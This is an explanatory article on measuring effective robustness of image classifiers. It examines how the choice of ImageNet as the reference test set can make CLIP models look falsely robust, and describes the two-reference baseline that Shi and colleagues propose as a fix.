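# Effective robustness and the choice of in-distribution reference set

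## What effective robustness measures and why the reference test set is in dispute

Effective robustness measures how much better an image classifier does on pictures unlike its training data than its ordinary accuracy would predict. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) proposed the measure in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* because better classifiers tend to do better on all kinds of pictures. A high score on unfamiliar pictures may therefore reflect only a good classifier, so the score is compared with those of other models that have the same ordinary accuracy.

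In practice, "ordinary accuracy" has nearly always meant accuracy on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes that has been the field's standard benchmark for more than a decade. This was a natural choice while all the models being compared were trained on ImageNet. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI applied the measure to CLIP, a family of models trained instead on images and captions from the web, and found what looked like a very large gain in robustness. Researchers have since questioned whether ImageNet is the right reference test set for a model that was not trained on it.

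### Familiar data, shifted data and the standard test sets

A model's in-distribution (ID) accuracy is its accuracy on test data from the same distribution as its training data. Researchers usually get this test data by collecting one pool of images, training on most of it and holding back the rest. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on test data from a different distribution. Taori and colleagues call a distribution shift synthetic when researchers create it by altering existing images, for example by adding noise or simulated fog. In a natural shift, the images are unaltered but differ from the training data because people took, drew or gathered them differently.

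Success on one kind of shift is a poor guide to success on the other. Among the models that Taori and colleagues tested, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to a natural shift, and for adversarial perturbations (tiny changes computed to fool a model) the correlation was about zero. The debate over CLIP concerns natural shifts, and four test sets carry most of it:

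- ImageNet-V2 consists of 10,000 new photographs that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected by repeating ImageNet's own procedure, down to the Flickr searches and the labelling instructions.
- ImageNet-R, introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), holds 30,000 artistic renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch, from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, holds sketch-like images that match ImageNet's validation set in categories and scale.
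- ObjectNet shows objects against random backgrounds, at random rotations and from random viewpoints. In *ObjectNet*, the paper that introduced the set, object detectors perform 40 to 45% worse on it than on other benchmarks.

Drawings and paintings count as a shift because ImageNet's annotators were told to accept only photographs, as *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) points out. The status of ImageNet-V2 is less settled. Taori and colleagues treat it as a natural shift, whereas *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) lists it among the in-distribution tests, next to the original validation set of 50,000 images. Which test sets count as in-distribution is therefore partly a matter of convention, even for models trained on ImageNet.

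ObjectNet shares only 113 classes with ImageNet, and ImageNet-R only 200. Picking among 200 labels is easier than picking among 1,000, so researchers keep the comparison fair by computing ImageNet accuracy on the shared classes alone. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), which still uses ImageNet-R, also restricts the models' predictions to those 200 classes on both test sets.

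### The accuracy trend

When Recht and colleagues ran existing models on ImageNet-V2, accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points, although they had tried to copy the original test as closely as they could. AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in vision, went from 56.5% to 44.0%, and the best model they tested from 82.9% to 72.2%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, however. A single straight line described the relation well:

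new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

The slope is slightly above 1, so each point gained on the old test came with a little more than a point on the new one. This was evidence against the suspicion that a decade of tuning on the same test images had inflated the scores, because the later, more heavily tuned models should then have lost the most on the new test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder for the models.

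Taori and colleagues extended the exercise to 204 ImageNet models and seven natural shifts. They drew the line through 78 standard models, which were trained only on ImageNet and without any technique intended to make them robust. ImageNet accuracy predicted shifted accuracy almost perfectly on ImageNet-V2 (r² = 1.00 after rounding) and very well on ObjectNet (r² = 0.95). In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues looked for the same pattern in other tasks, including satellite images and wildlife photographs, with more than 3,000 trained models. Changing the architecture, the training time or the number of training images moved a model along the line but not off it. Even nearest-neighbour classifiers and other methods older than deep learning fell on the same line as neural networks.

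This accuracy trend is an empirical regularity that does not always hold. On a set of tissue slides from different hospitals, Miller and colleagues found models with 95% ID accuracy whose OOD accuracy ranged from about 50%, which is chance in a two-class task, to 95%. The trend also fails for some kinds of added noise. Effective robustness is a departure from the trend line, so it has no meaning where there is no line.

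Miller and colleagues also offer a simple mathematical model of why lines appear. It has two classes, each a round Gaussian cloud of points in d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by a factor α, multiplies their spread by γ, and adds a displacement in a random direction. For any linear classifier, OOD accuracy is then close to a linear function of ID accuracy with slope α/γ, after both are probit-transformed (the probit is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, very similar in shape to the logit described below). The deviation from the line shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The proof assumes that the classifier is independent of the random direction of the shift. A classifier trained on other data may violate this assumption, since those data could carry information about the shift, and Miller and colleagues note that it could then lie above the line.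 Real photographs are far from Gaussian clouds, so the model illustrates a possible mechanism but does not establish that it causes the lines seen in real data.

### The baseline function and the residual

A straight line through raw accuracies cannot be right over the whole range, because accuracy stops at 0 and 100%. The standard remedy is the logit transform,

logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)),

which stretches the scale near both ends. Going from 95% to 96% is a step about six times as long on the logit scale as going from 50% to 51%, and this fits the intuition that the last few errors are the hardest to remove. Its inverse, expit, turns a logit back into an accuracy. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the resulting baseline function as

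β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b).

Here x is a model's accuracy on the reference test set, the one that serves to predict OOD accuracy, and β(x) is the accuracy one should expect from it on the shifted test set. Linear regression over a group of baseline models supplies the slope w and the intercept b. The effective robustness of a model f is what remains after subtraction:

ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(reference accuracy of f).

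Shi and colleagues call this quantity single-ID effective robustness, because it rests on one reference test set.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the regression gives w = 1 and b = −0.6, and a model scores 75% on the reference set. The logit of 0.75 is 1.099. Subtracting 0.6 gives 0.499, and applying expit gives a predicted accuracy of 62.2% on the shifted set. If the model actually scores 68% there, its effective robustness is +5.8 percentage points. The size of the accuracy drop alone is a bad guide to effective robustness, because the expected drop depends on reference accuracy. The same line predicts 83.2% on the shifted set for a model that scores 90% on the reference set, a drop of 6.8 points, compared with 12.8 points for the model at 75%. If both models scored exactly as predicted, both would have zero effective robustness despite their different drops.

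A training technique can move a model above the line while lowering its accuracy on both test sets, so a positive value alone is not a reason to use the technique. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change a technique makes to accuracy on the shifted test set. Few of the models they tested did well on both measures.

Most of the robustness techniques in their collection left models close to the line on natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but the gains were small and inconsistent. On ImageNet-V2, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line, and several networks first trained on a billion Instagram images were about 1.5 points above it. A network trained on 300 million images at Google was 0.2 points below the line. On ImageNet-R, the gains were far larger for some of these models,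 up to 29.1 points, but not for all of them.

### The claim about zero-shot CLIP models

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector, or list of numbers. Training takes a large batch of pairs and adjusts both encoders so that the vectors of an image and its own text point in similar directions, and the vectors of mismatched images and texts do not. This training does not use a fixed list of classes.

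To classify ImageNet pictures with such a model, one writes a short caption for each of the 1,000 classes, such as "A photo of a" followed by the class name. The text encoder turns each caption into a vector, and the image encoder does the same for the picture. The model computes the similarity between the picture's vector and each caption vector, converts the similarities into probabilities, and outputs the most probable class. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has had no training on the target dataset. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, about the same as the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples.

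Radford and colleagues placed their zero-shot CLIP models on Taori and colleagues' plot, with ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis and average accuracy over seven natural shifts on the vertical axis. The ImageNet-trained models lay along their usual line, and every zero-shot CLIP model lay well above it. The gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy shrank by up to 75%, far more than any technique aimed at robustness had achieved on natural shifts.

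The average needs careful interpretation because three of its seven datasets can put ImageNet classifiers at a disadvantage. One is ImageNet-A, whose makers kept only images that an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 had misclassified. This selection works against similar ImageNet-trained models in particular, and Shi and colleagues leave ImageNet-A out of their comparisons because it behaves differently. The other two are video datasets with broad categories such as "person". An ImageNet classifier has to pool its outputs for baseball players, bridegrooms and scuba divers to predict that category, while CLIP can use the word directly. Radford and colleagues report that tailoring the class names to each dataset raised average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly through large improvements on a few datasets.

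Radford and colleagues had reason to expect some gain. Networks are very good at finding patterns that hold across their training set, and some of these are accidents of how people assembled it, such as a typical background or camera angle. Such patterns raise accuracy on test images from the same source but are unreliable on images from elsewhere. A model that has never trained on ImageNet has had no opportunity to learn the patterns peculiar to ImageNet, so they should not inflate its score there. Radford and colleagues add in a footnote that a zero-shot model can still exploit accidental patterns that its own training data share with the test set.

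A further experiment by Radford and colleagues was consistent with this reasoning. They trained a simple classifier on CLIP's image features using ImageNet's labelled examples. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly, and almost all of the effective robustness disappeared. Of the seven shifted sets, accuracy clearly improved only on ImageNet-V2, the near-copy of ImageNet. They left open whether training on ImageNet causes the fragility of ordinary models, because the size and variety of CLIP's data, or the use of language as supervision, might also account for the zero-shot results.

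### What the horizontal axis means

The prediction starts from a model's ImageNet accuracy. For a ResNet trained on ImageNet, this is ID accuracy in the strict sense. For a zero-shot CLIP model, ImageNet is a different dataset from the one it was trained on, with its own sources, labelling rules and 1,000 classes, so accuracy on it is already a mild form of OOD accuracy. The plot puts both groups of models on the same horizontal axis, but that axis measures ID accuracy only for the ImageNet-trained group. The line used to predict OOD accuracy for both groups is fitted to the ImageNet-trained models.

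Miller and colleagues noted in 2021 that the meaning of "ID" changes once a model has learned from additional data, but they kept the label for the task's own dataset by convention. Shi and colleagues regard this convention as a source of error. If a CLIP model's ImageNet score understates how well it does on data like its own, the baseline function predicts too low an accuracy on the shifted set, and the accuracy above that prediction looks like robustness. In their experiments, the ranking of ImageNet-trained models and models trained on image-text data reverses when the reference set comes from the image-text data instead. They propose a baseline that uses reference sets from each training distribution together.

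Radford and colleagues predicted a smaller drop for CLIP precisely because ImageNet is not its ID test set. CLIP's distance above the line can therefore be read either as a benefit of not having specialised in ImageNet or as a result of using a reference test set that doesn't match CLIP's training data. The second reading is hard to test directly on OpenAI's models, because OpenAI released CLIP's code and weights but not the training pairs that others would need to draw a matching test set. Most of the relevant experiments instead use CLIP models trained on openly documented collections, chiefly YFCC-15M, which contains about 15 million captioned photographs from Flickr, and LAION, a much larger set of images and texts from the web.

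## How a mismatch between training data and reference set produces an apparent gain

Researchers can hold out some images from an open dataset such as YFCC-15M as a second reference test set and check whether CLIP models still show higher effective robustness. The reversals that Shi and colleagues found this way follow from how effective robustness is calculated.

Suppose a model trained on ImageNet and a model trained on captioned Flickr photographs have the same accuracy on a shifted test set. The Flickr model scores lower on ImageNet's own test images because, unlike the ImageNet model, it was not trained on images that the same people collected and labelled in the same way. The baseline function therefore predicts a lower OOD accuracy for the Flickr model, and its actual accuracy exceeds that prediction by more. This larger difference counts as greater effective robustness, although the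 Flickr model classifies the shifted images no more accurately than the ImageNet model.

### Reversals on ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.2

In their main comparison, Shi and colleagues test 36 models trained on ImageNet and 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, with ImageNet-V2 as the shifted test set. The ImageNet group includes ordinary classifiers and CLIP models, which they trained by giving each picture a caption made from its class name. The two groups therefore differ more in their data than in their training method. To get models of widely varying accuracy, they trained many of them on random subsets containing 5% to 50% of a dataset.

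The photographs in YFCC-15M have no class labels, so Shi and colleagues used Flickr tags to label a test set. They searched each photograph's tags for ImageNet class names and kept the photograph only if exactly one class matched. They held out 50 photographs from every class with at least 100 such photographs, which gave 22,550 test images in 451 classes. They computed all accuracies on the classes that the test sets in the comparison share.

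When ImageNet accuracy is on the horizontal axis, the line through the YFCC models is above the line through the ImageNet models, except at extremely low accuracy. Earlier work interpreted this as a robustness gain. When accuracy on the YFCC test set is on the horizontal axis instead, the line through the ImageNet models is mostly higher. Both plots show the same models with the same ImageNet-V2 scores. A reader who saw only the second plot would conclude that training on ImageNet makes a model more robust than training on YFCC-15M.

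That conclusion would be no better supported than the original one, because a YFCC test set is out of distribution for the ImageNet models, just as ImageNet is for the YFCC models. The reversal shows that neither plot alone is enough to determine which group is more robust. The automatic labels may also have contributed to the reversal. Flickr users wrote both the tags used to generate the labels and the captions that the YFCC models trained on, so these models may have learned naming habits that an ImageNet model could not have learned. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that human labelling could produce a better test set.

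A second reversal involves no image-text models. CIFAR-10 is a set of small images in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.2 is a newly collected counterpart, as ImageNet-V2 is to ImageNet. Shi and colleagues compared 21 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with 89 trained on ImageNet, after mapping a subset of ImageNet's classes onto the ten of CIFAR-10. The ImageNet models do better on CIFAR-10.2 than CIFAR-10 models of equal reference accuracy when CIFAR-10 is the reference, as Miller and colleagues had also reported, but worse when ImageNet is the reference. Like CLIP models in the main debate, the ImageNet models look robust when the reference set matches the other models' training data instead of their own. Since all of these models are ordinary classifiers, neither captions nor zero-shot classification can explain the reversal.

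### A worked example

A small invented example shows how large the effect can be. Let x be a model's accuracy on one reference test set and y its accuracy on another, and suppose that every model, whatever its training data, obeys the same rule:

logit(OOD) = 0.5 · logit(x) + 0.5 · logit(y) − 0.5.

By construction, the two reference accuracies fully determine OOD accuracy, so no model is more robust than any other. Model A was trained on data like the first reference set and scores 70% on x and 50% on y. Model B was trained on data like the second and scores 50% on x and 70% on y. The logit of 0.7 is 0.847 and the logit of 0.5 is zero, so the rule gives both models a logit of −0.076, or 48.1% accuracy on the shifted set.

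Now suppose that a researcher has only the first reference set and fits the baseline to models like A. In this group, accuracy on y is always somewhat lower than accuracy on x, according to logit(y) = logit(x) − 0.847. Substituting this into the rule gives the line that the researcher will find:

logit(OOD) = logit(x) − 0.924.

The line fits A's group perfectly. It predicts 28.4% for model B, which scores 50% on x. B reaches 48.1%, so it appears to have 19.7 points of effective robustness. If B's group is the mirror image of A's, a researcher who has only the second reference set makes the opposite mistake and attributes the same 19.7 points to model A.

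| Invented model | Accuracy on x | Accuracy on y | OOD accuracy | Predicted from x by the line of A's group | Predicted from y by the line of B's group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 50% | 48.1% | 48.1% | 28.4% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 48.1% | 28.4% | 48.1% |

### The size of the false gain

The same steps work for any weights. Suppose that all models obey

logit(OOD) = w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b,

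and that a researcher fits a baseline to group A using x alone. The baseline then contains, without the researcher's knowledge, the value of logit(y) that is typical of group A at each value of x. When a model from group B has a different value of logit(y), the baseline misses by

false gain (in logits) = w₂ · [logit(y) of the B model − logit(y) of an A model with the same x].

The false gain therefore equals the weight on the omitted reference multiplied by the difference between the two groups on that reference when they are equal on the other. In the example, this is 0.5 × (0.847 + 0.847) = 0.847 logits, which is the distance from 28.4% to 48.1%. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. A regression that leaves out a relevant variable attributes its effect to the remaining variables. Here, it attributes the effect of y to a model's group, and so to its training data.

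A false gain appears only if the omitted accuracy has some weight and the groups differ on it. If y rises in step with x inside group A, OOD accuracy will follow x in a straight line there, with no sign of a missing variable. The near-perfect trends among ImageNet models are therefore compatible with a large error for models trained on something else. The difference between the groups can also vary with x, in which case their lines have different slopes and may cross. This could be why the YFCC models' advantage on ImageNet-V2 disappears at extremely low accuracies, although Shi and colleagues offer no explanation.

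A given error in logits is also smaller in percentage points when accuracy is high. The error of 0.847 logits that raised a prediction from 28.4% to 48.1% would raise a prediction of 90% only to 95.5%. When a researcher fits one baseline to both groups, the line passes between them, so the error appears as a gain for one group and a loss for the other. Shi and colleagues fit their baselines this way. With ImageNet as the only reference, the effective robustness of their YFCC models averages +2.6 points and that of their ImageNet models averages −1.6 points.

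On ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, the order does not fully reverse. With ImageNet as the reference, the YFCC models again have higher effective robustness than the ImageNet models. With the YFCC test set as the reference, the two groups are about equal.

The formula allows for this in two ways. ImageNet accuracy may have almost no weight of its own in predicting accuracy on renditions, so leaving it out would create almost no false advantage. This is plausible because ImageNet's annotators were supposed to reject drawings and paintings. Alternatively, the YFCC models may have a real advantage on renditions that happens to cancel the false advantage ImageNet models gain from the YFCC reference.

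These two possibilities can look identical in the plots. In the invented example, setting w₁ to 0 and w₂ to 1 puts group B 1.69 logits above group A when plotted against the first reference and level with it when plotted against the second. Setting both weights to 0.5 and giving every model in group B a real gain of 0.847 logits on the shifted set produces the same gaps. The pair of ImageNet-R plots is therefore weaker evidence against a real gain than the ImageNet-V2 pair, where the leading group changes with the reference set.

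### Training source and separate trends

The derivation assumes that training data can make models with equal ImageNet accuracy differ in other ways that affect their performance on the shifted test set. A good deal of evidence supports this, some of it from researchers who treated the gains as real.

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined five possible causes of CLIP's position above the ImageNet line: the size of the training set, its distribution, language during training, language at test time, and the contrastive loss (CLIP's objective of matching images with their texts). To separate language from data, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images and trained CLIP models on these pairs. The models roughly followed the same trends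 as ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Fang and colleagues also matched the performance of CLIP training on YFCC-15M without any language model. They trained on the images alone, then on class labels extracted from the captions with a simple text search. They concluded that the training distribution accounts for almost all of the robustness and that language contributes little or nothing directly.

This is good evidence against language as the cause. It is much weaker evidence that varied web data make a model robust, because changing the training distribution also changes whether ImageNet is a matching reference. The CLIP models show no gain when trained on ImageNet's own pictures, where ImageNet accuracy is ID accuracy, but they do show one when trained on YFCC-15M, where it is not. A real benefit of the data and an error from the reference set would both produce this result. Both would also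 fit another finding that Fang and colleagues rely on, that training on a random subset of the same data leaves effective robustness unchanged. A random subset has the same distribution as the full dataset, so it matches the reference set to the same degree.

CLIP models can also follow different trends when none of them has trained on ImageNet. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained CLIP models with the same image encoder on six collections: YFCC-15M, a sample of LAION, Conceptual Captions (images and texts from assorted web pages), RedCaps (from Reddit), a crawl of the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and a set of images from Wikipedia. ImageNet was the reference throughout. All six groups fell on the same line on ImageNet-V2, but they separated on the other test sets, in an order that varied by test set. Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch, RedCaps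 had the most effective robustness on ObjectNet, and LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock led on ImageNet-R.

We would expect the six groups to share a line on ImageNet-V2 if they have had about equally little exposure to ImageNet's way of collecting pictures, which ImageNet-V2 repeats. On the other test sets, something besides ImageNet accuracy evidently affects accuracy, and the six sources provide different amounts of it. It could be accuracy on images like the training data, which a suitable reference set would measure. It could also be exposure to sketches or odd viewpoints, in which case the test set is less of a shift for some models than for others.

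Nguyen and colleagues also trained models on a blend of 7.5 million pairs each from YFCC and LAION. The line for these models lay between the lines for the two single-source groups, and it stayed there when they used all 30 million pairs. Varying the proportions moved the line smoothly between the two single-source lines. Averaging the outputs of a YFCC model and a LAION model with equal weights gave accuracies on the same line as the half-and-half blend. They describe this as diluting the better source's robustness. A false gain would behave in the same way, because changing the blend also gradually moves a model's accuracy on the omitted reference from one group's level to the other's.

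They wrote that it is unclear what "in-distribution" should mean for models trained on large general collections, so they defined robustness through two related test sets, such as ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch, without requiring that either match the training data. This makes the definition consistent, but a model can still do relatively badly on the first test set because its training data came from elsewhere, and it will then look robust on the second.

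OpenAI's models differ from LAION-trained ones too. In *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon compared 51 zero-shot CLIP models of these two kinds with 127 models that had no image-text training. They used ImageNet-X, which labels ImageNet's validation images by how the object looks unusual, such as in its pose, shape, colour or background. For each of ten such factors, they plotted accuracy on the affected images against accuracy on the whole set.

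The two CLIP groups formed distinct trends on every factor. At equal overall accuracy, LAION models did better on images with unusual shapes, and OpenAI's models did better on those with unusual backgrounds and poses. Both axes use the same collection of ImageNet pictures, so two CLIP models with equal ImageNet accuracy can classify different images correctly. An ImageNet score therefore misses differences between models that depend on the source of their training data. Models trained on 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion LAION pairs shared one trend, which suggests that the trend depends on the source of the data rather than its quantity. Using fewer captions per class at test time lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's models, but they stayed on their trend for unusual patterns, the one factor that Tu and colleagues plotted.

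The separation also appears in out-of-distribution detection, where a model has to flag images that belong to none of its classes. (This is separate from OOD accuracy, which is measured on images that do belong to one of them.) Tu and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy predicts detection performance well among CLIP models from a single source, but that OpenAI's models and LAION models follow different trends. At equal ImageNet accuracy, OpenAI's models detected better on three of the five test collections. So results from LAION models can't be assumed to hold for OpenAI's, even though the training method is nearly the same.

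A later study, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024), raised the number of zero-shot CLIP models to 84. The additions included 25 models trained on subsets of CommonPool, which draws on the same web crawl as LAION. These models extended the comparison to lower accuracies. The split by source remained, and it also appeared on NINCO, a detection benchmark whose makers removed images that belong to ImageNet classes. In retrieval, where a model matches images with captions, the OpenAI models departed only slightly from the LAION trend.

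Model architecture can also separate trends. In the same study, Tu and colleagues compared models trained on LAION under simulated fog, blur and other corruptions that take scene depth into account. Models with convolutional image encoders and those with transformer encoders still followed lines of different slope, and the difference grew with the severity of the corruption. These shifts are synthetic, however, and on natural ones Miller and colleagues had found that changing the architecture moves a model along the line.

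## How the baseline with two reference sets is built

If leaving out a reference accuracy produces the false gain, the obvious repair is to put that accuracy into the regression. Shi and colleagues do this with one test set for each training distribution in the comparison, and they call the result multi-ID effective robustness. For two training distributions, the baseline function becomes

β(x, y) = expit(w_x · logit(x) + w_y · logit(y) + b),

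where x and y are a model's accuracies on the two reference test sets. On the logit scale, this is a plane instead of a line. Effective robustness is still what remains after subtraction:

ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(x, y).

In the invented example with models A and B, this regression would recover the two weights of 0.5 and the intercept of −0.5. It would predict 48.1% for both models and give both an effective robustness of zero. It could not recover the weights from A's group alone, because logit(y) there is always logit(x) minus 0.847, so a baseline that uses only x fits exactly as well as one that divides the weight between x and y. The regression needs models in which the two accuracies are related in different ways, and producing those models takes most of the effort of building the baseline.

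### The procedure

1. Choose two training distributions. Shi and colleagues pair ImageNet with YFCC-15M, ImageNet with LAION-15M (a random sample of LAION-400M), and CIFAR-10 with ImageNet.
2. Prepare a labelled test set for each distribution and keep its images out of the training data.
3. Train models on each dataset and on random subsets of it (5% to 50%).
4. Train more models on blends of the two datasets.
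5. Compute every accuracy on the shared classes alone.
6. Fit w_x, w_y and b by ordinary least squares, which chooses the values that minimise the sum of squared differences between actual and predicted logits.
7. Turn each model's predicted logit back into an accuracy and subtract it from the model's actual accuracy on the shifted test set.

The comparison of ImageNet with YFCC uses 103 models, of which 36 are trained on ImageNet, 13 on YFCC and 54 on mixtures of the two. The comparison with LAION uses 107 models, including 14 trained only on LAION and 56 trained on mixtures. Shi and colleagues discard any model with less than 5% accuracy on ImageNet. To make a mixture, they draw a fraction λ of one dataset and 1 − λ of the other, with λ set to 0.01, 0.1, 0.25 or 0.5. YFCC-15M is more than ten times the size of ImageNet, so taking half of each gives about 0.64 million ImageNet images and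 7.4 million YFCC images.

Step 5 can shrink the test sets considerably. With ObjectNet's 113 shared classes, a reference set with 50 images per class contributes at most 5,650 images.

In step 6, all the models enter the same regression, so the baseline does not favour one kind of training data, unlike the ImageNet-only line of Taori and colleagues. A least-squares fit with an intercept makes the errors in logits average to zero over the fitted models, so effective robustness here is relative to the whole collection. Each model counts equally in the fit, so the 13 or 14 pure image-text models influence the plane much less than the other groups do.

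### Labels for image-text data

Shi and colleagues build the LAION test set by the same rules as the YFCC one, keeping an image only if exactly one class name matches. Because LAION has no tags, they search all the text that accompanies each image. The LAION set has 20,400 images in 408 classes, compared with 22,550 images in 451 classes for YFCC.

More than half of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are therefore missing from each set. An earlier use of the same idea by Fang and colleagues suggests why. They searched the titles and descriptions in YFCC-15M for class names and could label 11.4% of the images. These covered 953 classes, but the most common class had 280,351 images and the rarest had one.

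Fang and colleagues checked the Flickr text recovered for ImageNet's pictures and found the class name in the tags of 74%, the titles of 52% and the descriptions of 29%. Tags are the best single field to search, but searching them would still miss about a quarter of these pictures.

Some matching images will have the wrong label. Shirali and Hardt (2023), in *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, ran into this problem when building LAIONet, an ImageNet-like test set, by searching the text in LAION-400M. For example, "puma" is another name for ImageNet's cougar class, but on the web it usually refers to the brand. Matching names alone returned 21 million images, so Shirali and Hardt added a second filter that requires the text to be similar enough to the class's name and dictionary definition. Shi and colleagues describe no such filter, so their test sets probably contain such errors.

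The effect of label errors on the reference accuracy depends on whether the models make the same errors. Suppose that one label in ten is wrong and that no model ever predicts the wrong label. A model with a true accuracy of 50% will then score 45%, a loss of 0.20 logits, and a model with a true accuracy of 90% will score 81%, a loss of 0.75 logits. The intercept b can absorb a loss only if it is the same for every model. This loss grows with accuracy, so the points would bend away from a plane at the top of the range.

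Errors that some models share are a bigger problem. LAION may contain many images of shoes with "puma" in the caption, so a CLIP model trained on it may label a shoe "puma" and be marked correct. An ImageNet model could not have learned this. The error would inflate the CLIP model's reference accuracy and, unless the regression gave that reference set less weight, its predicted OOD accuracy. Image-text models would then look less robust than they are.

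Matching also selects images that are easy to name. People are more likely to mention an object when it is the main subject of the image, and the one-match rule removes images whose text names two classes. The test sets may therefore be easier than a random sample of the training data.

Shirali and Hardt's results suggest that selecting images by text distorts the set less than one might fear. In almost two-thirds of classes, the images in LAIONet varied significantly more than those in ImageNet. ImageNet models lost 5 to 12 points of accuracy on LAIONet. When Shirali and Hardt kept only the 50 best-matching images per class, which is closer in form to the sets Shi and colleagues use, models that did well on ImageNet still lost 7 to 10 points. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy differed by only 2% between LAIONet and ImageNet, although CLIP may have had an advantage because its text encoder helped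 select the images. Shirali and Hardt's explanation is that searching captions can select images only by what the captions say, whereas ImageNet's annotators saw the images and could favour typical ones.

Balancing the classes also moves the test set away from the training distribution. When Shirali and Hardt weighted the classes by how often they occur in LAIONet, the accuracy of ImageNet models fell another 5 to 10 points. A balanced test set is easier to compare with ImageNet, but it does not quite measure accuracy on data like LAION.

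### How well the plane fits

Shi and colleagues report two measures of fit. The first is the coefficient of determination,

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean).

The first measure, R², equals 1 if the baseline predicts every model's OOD accuracy exactly, and 0 if it does no better than predicting the average OOD accuracy for every model. The second is the mean absolute error, the average distance between actual and predicted OOD accuracy in percentage points. If half the models in a group are 3 points above the baseline and half are 3 points below, their average effective robustness is zero but their mean absolute error is 3 points.

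Shi and colleagues interpret a high R² as a sign that the models have similar effective robustness. This interpretation needs some caution because R² depends on how widely the accuracies vary, and training on small subsets makes them vary a great deal. In the YFCC comparison on ImageNet-V2, where the leading group changes with the reference set, a baseline with ImageNet as its only reference already has an R² of 0.990. The mean absolute error of 1.44 points better shows how far the models fall from the line. Adding a second reference also cannot lower R² on the models used in the fit, even if the new variable is useless, so the improvement must be judged by its size and by whether it extends to other models.

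A high R² also does not establish that the logit scale is the right one. *Accuracy on the Line* and similar work use the probit scale, and *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020) compares several baselines for ImageNet models. A straight line has an R² of 0.988 on the raw accuracies and 0.998 on the probit scale, while two joined line segments reach 0.997 on the raw accuracies. The plane is a reasonable extension of a line that has worked well, but a close fit does not show that OOD accuracy depends on the two reference accuracies in this way.

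### Why the fit includes mixed-data models

If each of the two pure groups follows a straight trend on the logit scale and the trends are parallel, the models form two parallel lines in a three-dimensional plot, with the two reference accuracies on the horizontal axes and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. A plane passes through any two parallel lines, however far apart they are. A plane fitted to these two groups alone would therefore fit perfectly, but the fit would provide no evidence about models with intermediate combinations of the two reference accuracies.

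Mixed-data models fill this space. Nguyen and colleagues had found that changing the proportions of a blend moves the accuracy trend smoothly from one source's line to the other's, so a range of blends should give a range of intermediate points. If these points lie far from the plane, the plane is wrong. (If they lie on it, the plane may still have absorbed a real benefit of the training data that grows in step with the proportions.)

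Shi and colleagues tested how much the blends matter by fitting the plane with and without them. They measured the mean absolute error of each fit on the mixed-data models.

| Shifted test set | ImageNet+YFCC, blends left out of the fit | ImageNet+YFCC, blends included | ImageNet+LAION, blends left out of the fit | ImageNet+LAION, blends included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
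| ImageNet-R | 1.30 | 1.21 | 1.56 | 1.19 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.98 | 0.94 | 2.62 | 2.03 |
| ObjectNet | 1.73 | 0.95 | 2.91 | 1.47 |

Including the blends in the fit inevitably improves the predictions somewhat, because the plane is then fitted to the same models it is tested on. The columns that exclude the blends are the stricter test. On ImageNet-V2, a plane fitted without any blends predicts the blends' accuracy to within about 0.7 points on average, which is good evidence that the surface between the two groups is close to flat.

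On ObjectNet, however, the error for the ImageNet+LAION models falls from 2.91 to 1.47 points, so the two pure groups alone do not determine the plane well. Shi and colleagues say the differences are not large, which is true in absolute terms, but an error of 2.9 points is about as large as the average gain that YFCC models show when ImageNet is the only reference.

### Where the procedure breaks down

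The method requires full knowledge of the training data, which rules out OpenAI's CLIP models and others trained on companies' internal datasets. Nguyen and colleagues also list ALIGN, BASIC, Florence and Flamingo among these. Outsiders cannot hold out a matching test set for such a model or train other models on subsets and blends of its data.

Extending the formula to more than two datasets is simple in principle, since each one adds another weighted logit. It is harder in practice because each dataset also requires more trained models, and Shi and colleagues leave this to future work. Each automatically labelled test set would also reduce the number of shared classes. Comparing the datasets two at a time avoids that reduction, but each pair then has its own plane, and the same ImageNet model can have a different effective robustness on each.

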